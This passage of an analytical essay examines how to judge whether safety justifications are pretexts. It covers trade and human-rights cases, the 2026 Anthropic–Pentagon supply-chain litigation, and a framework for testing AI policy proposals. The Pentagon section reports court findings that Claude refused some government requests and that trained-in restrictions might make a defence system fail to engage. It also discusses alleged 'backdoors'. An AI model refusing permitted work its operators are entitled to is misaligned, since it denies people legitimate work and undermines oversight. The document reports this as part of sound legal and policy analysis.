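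The Appellate Body relied on "warning signals" and did not need an admission that the ban was meant to protect Australian salmon farmers. There were three signals: the difference in treatment was arbitrary, it was large, and Australia had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. Two other facts counted against Australia. A draft government report in 1995 had recommended letting salmon in under conditions, but the final report a year later recommended keeping the ban and did not adequately explain the change. Australia also had no comparable controls on moving salmon within the country. None of these facts was conclusive alone, but together they showed that the ban was a disguised barrier to trade.

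This method needs a comparable risk, and a new technology may not have one. Inconsistency can also come from neglect, since a department that studies salmon for years may never have considered goldfish. A government can also fix an inconsistency by becoming stricter. In 1999 Australia began to allow salmon imports under conditions, but it also tightened its rules on other fish.

### A prisoner's midnight meeting

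Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids governments from restricting rights for any purpose the convention does not allow. This is hard to judge when a government has both an allowed purpose and a forbidden one.

Vano Merabishvili, a former interior minister and briefly prime minister of Georgia, became an opposition leader after his party lost power in 2012. In May 2013 the police arrested him on charges that included abuse of power. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that there were reasonable grounds to suspect him. But he said that guards took him from his cell one night that December to see the chief prosecutor, who offered to free him in return for information about a former prime minister's death and a former president's bank accounts.

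In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the court asked which purpose predominated, and said that the answer could change over time. It did not accept that the authorities had jailed Merabishvili mainly to remove him from politics, but it found that by December their main purpose in holding him had become getting information from him. Similarly, an AI regulator might suspend a company's work because of a real accident, then six months later keep the suspension in place mainly to make the company drop a lawsuit.

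The court allowed circumstantial evidence, including reports by outside observers, and no longer required direct proof of bad faith. The Georgian authorities denied that the meeting had happened, but the judges found Merabishvili's account convincing and the official inquiry into it full of gaps.

There is no standard measure for comparing one purpose with another, which is probably why the judges split nine to eight. A government can also get away with a bad purpose as long as the good one is slightly stronger. And the ruling came more than four years after the arrest, which would be a long time for an AI company to remain suspended.

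### Contrived reasons and punished speech

American courts usually ask only whether an agency's own file supports the reason it gave. They normally allow a search for evidence outside that file only after a strong showing of bad faith.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned a plan to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for an agency to request it before the Justice Department did. The Supreme Court held that the law allowed such a question and that the evidence before Ross could have supported his choice. But it sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because the reason he gave seemed "contrived". The administration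 soon dropped the question because it had to print the forms.

Officials who document their reasons carefully can pass this test more easily. Courts also trust officials more when they cite national security. A year earlier, in *Trump v. Hawaii*, the Supreme Court had upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. Trump had campaigned for a ban on Muslims, but the majority held that the order could plausibly serve its stated security purpose.

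A separate American test applies when someone says the government punished them for speaking. They have to show that the Constitution protects what they said, that the penalty would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the penalty. Officials can still win by proving they would have imposed the same penalty without the speech. Judges will consider officials' own words, the timing, and sworn evidence from outside the agency's file.

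The timing of a decision often doesn't show what caused it. Suppose a restaurant owner refuses to give an inspector free meals and complains to a newspaper on the same day. If the inspector closes the restaurant the next morning, hygiene probably wasn't the reason, but the owner can't tell whether the refusal or the complaint was.

### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

American courts faced much the same problem in 2026, in the dispute Gregory used as his main example of safety turning into coercion. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

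Anthropic's terms let Pentagon users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill targets without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. It argued that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI made possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare.

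The Pentagon also has a serious argument. Elected officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters for how the country fights. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. A commander under attack would not want to wait for that call. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

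Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January and gave a newspaper interview in February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he will designate it a supply chain risk, or compel it to supply Claude without restrictions |
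| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announces the designation and forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
| 2 March | Michael finishes a four-page memo on the risk |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs formal designations under two different laws |
| 4 March | Michael emails Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here" |
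| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |

A supply chain risk here is the danger that someone will tamper with a product before or after the government buys it. The label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Rita Lin, in California, provisionally blocked the measures in March and issued a permanent ruling on 27 August. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing, and gone beyond the law Hegseth cited. Any one of these findings would have justified her order, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

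Michael had warned in his memo of "backdoors" through which Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped the claim that Anthropic could access a model after delivering it. The evidence showed that the company could not change Claude once it was running on Pentagon systems, or even see what users typed. Every new version had to pass the Pentagon's own tests. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect, which left it with only the argument that it could not trust Anthropic.

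Lin found the reasons for this distrust in the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and of "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memo said the risk had grown partly because the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The same restrictions had been in force for two years, and the record did not mention a supply chain risk until the dispute was public.

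She also thought that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, but a government would not force a company it suspected of sabotage to supply software for weapons. Michael was still trying to close a contract the day after the designation. In April, Anthropic and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back from the public, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it.

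The government replied that it would have stopped negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin drew the opposite conclusion, that officials were ready to make a quiet deal once they had punished the company in public. Her explanation fits the events, but so does a simpler one, that the Pentagon wanted Claude on its own terms and used the designation as leverage. The stated risk of sabotage would still be a pretext, but the officials' anger at Anthropic's publicity would matter less.

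Lin left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers, and MeriTalk reports that by June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed only the second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon gets vital technology "during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

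At the hearing in May, the same judges seemed divided. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon would soon need a newer model, and that AI three months later would be "totally different". His remark is a partial answer to the argument that Anthropic cannot alter a delivered model, because the company still decides how to train the next one.

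On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted by MeriTalk.

The majority pointed to times when Claude had refused government requests. In one known case, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court counted the refusals even though Anthropic had resolved them. Counting them is defensible, because a commander under missile attack cannot wait for Anthropic to fix a refusal.

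The court also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Lin's order describes what seems to be the same incident, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive raised a question with a Pentagon contractor and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. The Pentagon could see the question as a supplier second-guessing a mission, but there is no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop the mission.

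Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at hostile acts such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith must drop them or risk being labeled a national security threat. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the same logic could cover a software company that cuts off customers who do not pay.

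Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now both rulings stand, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but it cannot enforce the wider ban.

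### Why the courts disagreed

The two courts were not answering quite the same question.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has to pose the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
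| **Measures under review** | The government-wide ban, the contractor boycott and one designation | The other designation |
| **Trust in the Pentagon's judgement** | Some, tested against officials' words and conduct | Considerable |
| **Cause of the penalty** | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

The wording of the laws explains much of the difference. A supplier that openly insists on a contract term is hard to call an adversary on that basis, but a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks does, in a plain sense, manipulate it. On the majority's reading, the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part, so both courts could be right on this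 point.

The two courts also considered different measures. Lin considered a boycott that extended to contractors' private business, which neither law authorises. The D.C. Circuit considered only an exclusion from defence work, which is much easier to connect with a worry about defence systems.

The difference in trust mattered most where there was little evidence. Both laws require the Pentagon to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin noted that nothing in the record showed which alternatives the Pentagon had considered. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could choose a clean break rather than a slow and expensive review of each system that used Claude.

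The courts, however, contradict each other on the cause of the penalty. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, so it would be strange if only one was retaliation. The majority's best evidence is his ultimatum of 24 February. He issued it two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he demanded a contract term, not silence. The Pentagon had also put up with Anthropic's public advocacy for years.

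Lin's best evidence is Michael's memo, which lists publicity among the things that raised the risk. He had no reason to include it if it made no difference to the decision. The government also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If so, signing would not have removed the danger, and the refusal to sign cannot fully explain the designation.

Both the refusal and the publicity probably mattered. The legal question is then whether Hegseth would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. Nobody can check, because by his own account no other supplier had ever raised these concerns.

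Politics doesn't neatly explain the split. Joe Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

### Four checks

These cases suggest four things a reader can check when an official says that a measure is about safety.

One test is consistency, meaning whether officials act as they would if they believed in the danger. The test requires naming a specific danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official who feared sabotage would have sent Michael's email of 4 March one time in 20, and an official who did not would have sent it half the time. A reader who had thought the two kinds of official equally likely should then put the chance of a sincere fear of sabotage at about 9%. But if the fear was that Claude might refuse an order, the email is no evidence against it, because a new contract could have reduced that risk. The threat to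 compel supply fits this fear too, since Hegseth wanted the model without its restrictions. The date of the ban also proves little, because 27 February was the deadline and any official would have acted then.

An apparent inconsistency can have an innocent explanation. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using software that it called a threat, but replacing a supplier takes time. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security regarded software made by the Russian company Kaspersky as a real threat, yet it gave agencies 90 days before they had to begin removing it.

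Another check is whether the measure fits the stated danger. Removing Claude from a missile system addresses a fear that the system might not fire. But *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* quotes Lin's example from March that the National Endowment for the Arts could no longer use Claude to design its website. A company that ran its customer service on Claude could not have worked for the military at all. Fear of sabotage or refusal in battle doesn't explain these bans, but a wish to punish Anthropic or pressure it to sign would. Poor fit can also result from haste, so it is stronger evidence if officials keep the extra restrictions after someone points them out. The government was still defending the wider ban in court in July.

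Statements officials make at the time of a decision, before they have to defend it, are usually better evidence of their reasons than later explanations. It also matters when the official reason appeared and who wrote it. Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions on 27 February, and Michael completed the risk memo three days later. Michael was also the Pentagon's negotiator, so he was assessing Anthropic's trustworthiness while arguing with the company. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes Lin's finding that the assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could have corrected if asked.

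However, this check works best on careless officials. A more disciplined government would have written the memo first, left the press coverage out of it and posted nothing, so the absence of an incriminating statement is only slight evidence of good faith. An insult from Trump is also weak evidence unless it comes with a penalty, because he insults many people he never punishes.

The last check, also used in the salmon dispute, is whether officials treat similar cases alike. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Congress wrote both laws with foreign threats in mind, such as Kaspersky and the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The only earlier public use of the 2018 law, in 2025, targeted Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with Russian ties, and covered only contracts with intelligence agencies. Anthropic,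 an American company that the Pentagon had vetted for 18 months, received a much broader penalty.

Other AI companies are a closer comparison. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the ban on Anthropic. Government lawyers argued in July that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate as it would a piece of hardware. That argument applies equally to OpenAI's models, which can also refuse requests. The relevant difference is that Anthropic had insisted on restrictions and might train them into its next model. This justifies more caution about using Anthropic's models in weapons systems, but it doesn't make the company similar to Huawei.

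Together, the checks suggest that the stated worry about sabotage was a pretext. They give less reason to doubt the narrower worry that Claude might refuse an order. That worry could well have been sincere, and it would have justified choosing another supplier. Neither worry can explain the boycott of Anthropic's private business.

### Anthropic's own reasons

Anthropic also cited safety to justify its position, so the same checks apply to it. Keeping the two restrictions put its $200 million agreement at risk, and the company later estimated that all the penalties together could cost it billions in 2026 revenue. A company that cared only about money might have signed without them. But the dispute also made Anthropic famous for its principles, and the D.C. Circuit noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, though Anthropic could not have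 counted on that in February.

Anthropic's stated reasons fit its restrictions reasonably well but not perfectly. If it restricts Claude's use in autonomous weapons because Claude is too unreliable, it should relax that restriction when a later model proves reliable enough. If it refuses even then, reliability was not the whole reason. Its terms protect Americans but not foreigners from mass surveillance, which fits its point about gaps in American law better than Amodei's broader warning about "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

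In an internal memo that he reportedly sent to staff on 27 February, and that leaked a few days later, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He said that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had kept its red lines, had not supported Trump and had backed AI regulation, a cause it also spends money on. This broadly matches his public statements, which is some evidence of sincerity, though he would have expected a memo to the whole staff to leak. He was also attacking his main competitor on the day it took the work. A further test would be whether Anthropic holds its private customers and other countries' armed forces to the same two restrictions.

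## Testing the design of a policy

Judge Lin could read Emil Michael's memo because Anthropic had sued. Most people who must take a position on an AI policy will never see a memo like that, but they can read the policy. Its text also tends to outlast its author's motives, because other officials will apply it after the author leaves.

Six questions help a reader judge a text:

1. Does it bind its own backers, including the state?
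2. Is it aimed at the stated danger and nothing wider?
3. Could a less intrusive measure make people just as safe?
4. Who outside the executive and the companies can check it?
5. When does it lapse?
6. Can officials use it against critics?

Most of these have a basis in human rights law. The first owes more to economics.

### The Siracusa Principles

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the treaty behind most of the standards in the Covid-19 index, also allows some limits on rights in normal times, for purposes such as public safety, but it gives few details. In 1984, 31 experts in international law met in Siracusa, Sicily, to work out when a government may restrict people's rights. They produced the Siracusa Principles, which are not a treaty, though human rights bodies often cite them.

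Under the principles, a limit on rights must have a basis in clear law, respond to a pressing need and be no more restrictive than its purpose requires. The government has to justify the limit, and people must be able to challenge its abuse. A government may not use national security as a pretext for vague or arbitrary limits. It must end emergency measures as soon as it can, and the legislature should regularly review whether they are still necessary.

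Under one of the principles, a government may suspend rights only in response to an actual or imminent danger, not "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". This makes emergency powers over AI harder to justify, because losing control of a superintelligence is, for now, a potential danger. Bostrom would reply that waiting until it is imminent could be fatal. But the condition applies only to suspending rights, so a government can still take many precautions without an emergency, such as requiring audits or even licences as ordinary public safety measures.

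The covenant protects people, not companies, so the principles apply to many AI rules only by analogy. A developer has weaker grounds to object to an inspection than a family has to object to a police search.

### Costly signals

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an employer who can't see ability might infer it from a degree. The degree is informative if able people find it easier to earn, even if they learn nothing useful. Similarly, a *costly signal* is an act that is easier for a sincere actor than for an insincere one.

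Suppose, with invented figures, that backing an AI law brings a developer good publicity worth $20 million. A developer that intends to test its models properly expects to pay $1 million in fines under the law, while one that intends to skip testing expects to pay $50 million. Only the careful developer gains by backing the law, so its support is evidence of sincerity. If a cap reduced the careless developer's expected fines to $3 million, both would gain, and their support wouldn't help tell them apart. Illinois's SB 315 caps the penalty at $3 million even for a repeated violation, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for it is fairly weak evidence of their sincerity.

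A $10 million registration fee would cost both developers the same, so paying it would not distinguish them, although it might keep small competitors out.

### Why the answers differ

Someone who supports a policy because they fear a technology should want it to apply no matter who owns the technology. If a model can escape from a test at OpenAI, a similar one can escape from a test at the Pentagon. An opportunistic company prefers duties that fall on its competitors, and an opportunistic official prefers power over companies to limits on his own agency. But some exemptions have innocent explanations. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, partly because the union's treaties leave national security to its members. That exemption leaves a real gap in safety, but it is weak evidence of opportunism.

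Vague wording suits opportunists because they can decide later what it covers. Sincere authors may also write broadly, since nobody knows which capabilities will turn out to be dangerous, but it would be better for them to list the dangers they know about and let a regulator add others after public notice.

Someone who writes a policy for the sake of safety also has no reason to include restrictions that don't make anyone safer. Sastry and colleagues consider, among other mechanisms, reports from cloud companies on how much computing their customers use for training, and hardware that would let a regulator enforce rules on chips remotely. If the aim is only to know who is training a frontier model, the reports may be enough, and an official who wants remote enforcement needs another reason for it. The comparison should be between measures that work equally well, because a lighter rule that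 fails to prevent a disaster can't replace a stricter one that would prevent it.

Outside checks help a sincere author find mistakes, while an opportunist has more to fear from what they might reveal. Secrecy is sometimes justified. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That supports having government reviewers, but a court or congressional committee could still check their work in private.

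An expiry date forces a government to justify a policy again, which is harder if the danger was an excuse. The lack of one is weaker evidence of opportunism when the danger is permanent, as with food hygiene laws, which people don't expect to expire. Expiry dates matter most for exceptional powers, such as a minister's power to shut a company down.

Finally, a policymaker who only wants safety loses nothing by forbidding officials to consider what a company or citizen has said in public. When Trump signed his June order on AI, the White House posted that it was not overseeing models because doing so "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation", as quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. But three months earlier it had blacklisted Anthropic using powers it already had, so declining to create a new power does not protect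 critics from existing ones.

### Weighing an answer

Bayes' rule shows how far each answer should change a reader's mind. The reader starts with the odds that a proposal is sincere, then multiplies them by the share of sincere proposals that have a certain feature, divided by the share of opportunistic ones that have it. Nobody has measured these shares for AI policy, so the rates below are invented.

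Suppose a reader thinks a proposal is equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic, so the odds that it is sincere are 1 to 1. He then finds that it binds its backers. If 60% of sincere proposals and 20% of opportunistic ones do this, the odds triple to 3 to 1, or 75%. He also finds that it has no expiry date. If 50% of sincere proposals and 75% of opportunistic ones lack one, the odds fall by a third to 2 to 1, or about 67%.

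A more suspicious reader who started at odds of 1 to 4 would end at 1 to 2, or 33%. The two readers could agree on every clause and rate but disagree about whether the author is probably sincere.

The answers are not independent, so treating them as if they were can mislead. Suppose that 60% of sincere proposals and 20% of opportunistic ones also require an outside auditor. A reader who finds that a proposal both binds its backers and requires an auditor, and multiplies by 3 twice, gets odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. But if drafters always copy the two clauses together from the same model law, the auditor adds no information and the odds should stay at 3 to 1. The second multiplier should therefore be based only on proposals that bind their backers. If 90% of the sincere ones and 60% of the opportunistic ones also require an auditor, the multiplier is only 1.5 and the odds are 4.5 to 1, or about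 82%.

The other problem is that opportunists copy easily added features once they know people look for them. At the rates above, half of sincere proposals and a quarter of opportunistic ones have an expiry date, so finding one doubles the odds that a proposal is sincere. If journalists started praising expiry dates and opportunists added them to half of their proposals, finding one would no longer change the odds.

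Someone who expects the legislature to renew a law gives up especially little by accepting an expiry date. In the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Support for a clause that exposes its backer to large fines, or takes a decision out of his hands, is harder to fake because he bears the burden himself.

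### The June order on frontier models

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

The order published by the White House gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review, including the secret benchmark of hacking ability that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses to identify "covered frontier models". A developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which officials help select. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as an expansion of voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing. The order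 has no expiry date and requires no report to Congress.

Officials presented the finished framework to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but a source familiar with the briefing said that neither criterion was clearly defined. The framework does not appear to cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some people think this helps the developers of open-weight models because they avoid a review, while others fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

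CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still secret. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The order does well on some of the six questions. It targets hacking, a danger that OpenAI's models demonstrated the following month, and it is voluntary. It does badly on outside checks. The benchmark may have to stay secret, but that does not justify hiding the definitions or the rules for choosing trusted partners. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of R Street, who wants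 lighter regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". He may be right in practice, because a company that depends on federal contracts could find it hard to refuse a review.

A bill that Gottheimer introduced on 10 November with Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican, would make the review compulsory. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take another 30. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline. That exception would stop officials from blocking a critic's model by never finishing the review, but it would also let developers release a dangerous model if the agency had too few staff to review it in time.

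### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding".

The AI Responsibility Accord is one page long and has four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator then checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. The companies also promise that their models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted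 in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. None of the four layers requires a company to publish an auditor's findings or send them to a regulator. The accord therefore resembles the audit laws in Illinois and California but lacks most of the provisions that would make an audit damaging to a careless company. Joe Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, so signing another set was easy and is weak evidence of concern for safety.

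On 3 December the companies and the Super Intelligence Force agreed on dates that made the accord more specific. Each company is to hire an auditor by 31 December. According to CNA, it is also to announce by then how it will put its controls in place, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. These dates are useful because outsiders can check whether the companies meet some of them. For example, a journalist can ask all six companies on 1 January who their auditor is.

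### Four proposals compared

The table applies the six questions to the accord and three other proposals. Three of the four have written commitments that a reader can test. Bannon appears not to have published a draft of either his executive action or his quarantine, so the answers for him are based on his speeches and could change if he publishes one.

| | White House Accord | Sanders's ban | Bannon's executive action and quarantine | Illinois's SB 315 |
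|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is in writing** | One signed page | A bill, with official summaries | No known draft | An enacted law |
| **Binds its backers and the state?** | Weakly: companies face no penalties, and the four layers put no duty on the government | Partly: it covers any "person or entity", but the summaries don't make clear whether that includes the military | Doubtful: Trump would issue the orders and could change them | Partly: it binds OpenAI and Anthropic, but a state can't regulate federal laboratories |
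| **Aimed only at the danger?** | Yes: mainly hacking and biological or chemical threats | Partly: it bans systems that could disempower humanity, but also harmless ones that outperform people in most domains | No: it would keep Chinese nationals out of labs and Chinese entities out of capital markets | Yes: it defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and damage |
| **Is there a less intrusive way?** | Hardly, though this one may not work | Perhaps: tests before release are lighter, but too late if building the system is the danger | Probably: chip controls or inspections would affect fewer people | Hardly: companies mostly follow their own safety plans |
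| **Who outside can check it?** | Auditors the companies choose, reporting to their boards | Courts; an expert board can only advise | Courts, with Congress left out | Auditors the companies hire, the state and courts |
| **When does it lapse?** | No date; companies can stop complying | The ban never does; the pause ends when a new department has rules | No date; a president can revoke it | No known date; legislators can repeal it |
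| **Usable against critics?** | Little direct power, but vague promises invite selective blame | Yes: a department under the president would review models, though prison requires a conviction | Yes: the president would act alone | Less easily: duties are fairly specific and fines are capped |

The accord gets several good answers because it does little. A proposal to do nothing would also be narrow, intrude on nobody and give officials no power to use against critics, so adding up the good answers would produce a misleading score. SB 315 does well partly because it does little, although it legally requires incident reports and audits.

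Sanders and Casar had narrowed their early summary's broad definition of superintelligence by the time they introduced the bill. The 23 September announcement, reproduced by the Orlando Advocate, covers AI that exceeds people "across most domains". The later wording is less likely to cover chatbots already on sale. This is mild evidence of sincerity, because a sponsor who mainly wanted power over AI companies would have had reason to keep the broader definition.

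A more serious weakness is that the end of the pause depends on the new department. A president who disliked the pause could end it within a month by having his appointees write weak rules, and one who wanted leverage over the companies could prolong it for years by leaving the department unstaffed. Congress could reduce both risks by setting minimum standards for the rules and a date on which the pause would end unless legislators renewed it. The Los Angeles Times reported that the bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress of 2026, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it in the next Congress and could make these changes then.

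Bannon could also answer some of the questions better in writing. He told his audience in September, "We need time", and Scripps News described the quarantine as something to keep in place while the United States wrote its own rules. A draft order could accordingly give the quarantine an end date and restrict it to chips and the largest data centres. If he had the chance to draft such an order and still included capital markets, this would suggest he wants the break with China for its own sake.

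### How the tests go wrong

At the invented rates above, someone who rejected every proposal that didn't bind its backers would reject 40 of every 100 sincere proposals and accept 20 of every 100 opportunistic ones.

Sincerely motivated policies often do badly on the six questions because they were written in a hurry. In March 1933, with banks shut across the United States, Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act in a day. The House debated it for about 40 minutes, and most members had not seen the text. The act gave the president wide powers over banking in any national emergency he declared, with no expiry date. Few people would call the banking panic a pretext, and the act helped to end it. Within two weeks of the banks' reopening, Americans had returned more than half of the cash they had been hoarding. But 40 years later a Senate committee found that Franklin Roosevelt's declaration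 of emergency was still in force. Someone applying the six questions in 1933 would have correctly seen the danger of the powers but could have wrongly concluded that Roosevelt's motives were opportunistic.

A reader can partly correct for haste by asking the questions again once the panic is over. Legislators who rushed a law through for good reasons should be willing to fix it a year later, as Congress eventually did with its toy testing rules.

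A careful opportunist can design a policy that does well on all six questions. For example, a large developer might draft a law on models that could help make biological weapons. The law would bind the developer and government laboratories, require audits and public reports, expire after five years and forbid punishing anyone for speech. But a definition near the end would require auditors to have already evaluated three frontier models. If only one firm has done so, and the developer owns a third of it, the developer would profit from the audits. The six questions would not reveal this because they are mostly about the abuse of power. Even so, the law might make people safer, and the best response might be to change the definition and pass the law.

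The charge of opportunism is also a political weapon because it is easy to make and hard to disprove. AI companies now face it whatever they do, since a company that warns about the danger but keeps developing AI looks insincere, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI developers of coordinating to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring. The suits may have merit, because competitors who meet regularly to set safety standards, as the accord requires, could use the meetings to exclude other companies. But a court would need evidence that they had done so, and readers should also want evidence before they accept the charge.

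People can misuse the six questions in the same way by asking them only of policies they already dislike. Someone who demands an expiry date for a licensing law should also demand one for a federal law that stops states from regulating AI. It also helps to ask an accuser which clause he objects to and what change would satisfy him. Thierer and Americans for Responsible Innovation want opposite things from AI policy, but both object to the June framework's secrecy, and the White House could meet that objection by publishing the framework.

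## Deciding whether to join a coalition

Thierer and Americans for Responsible Innovation could jointly ask the White House to publish the June framework without either changing its mind about regulation. Most offers of alliance require more compromise. Suppose a small group wants governments to prevent a loss of control over advanced AI. A much larger movement offers to campaign with it for mandatory testing, but also wants to bar foreign researchers from AI laboratories, which the group thinks is wrong. The group has to decide whether the extra support is worth having.

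### What an alliance can bring

The simplest argument for joining a coalition is that laws need majorities. Even if every Democrat in the new Senate supported an AI law, it could need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed it, overriding him could take up to 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

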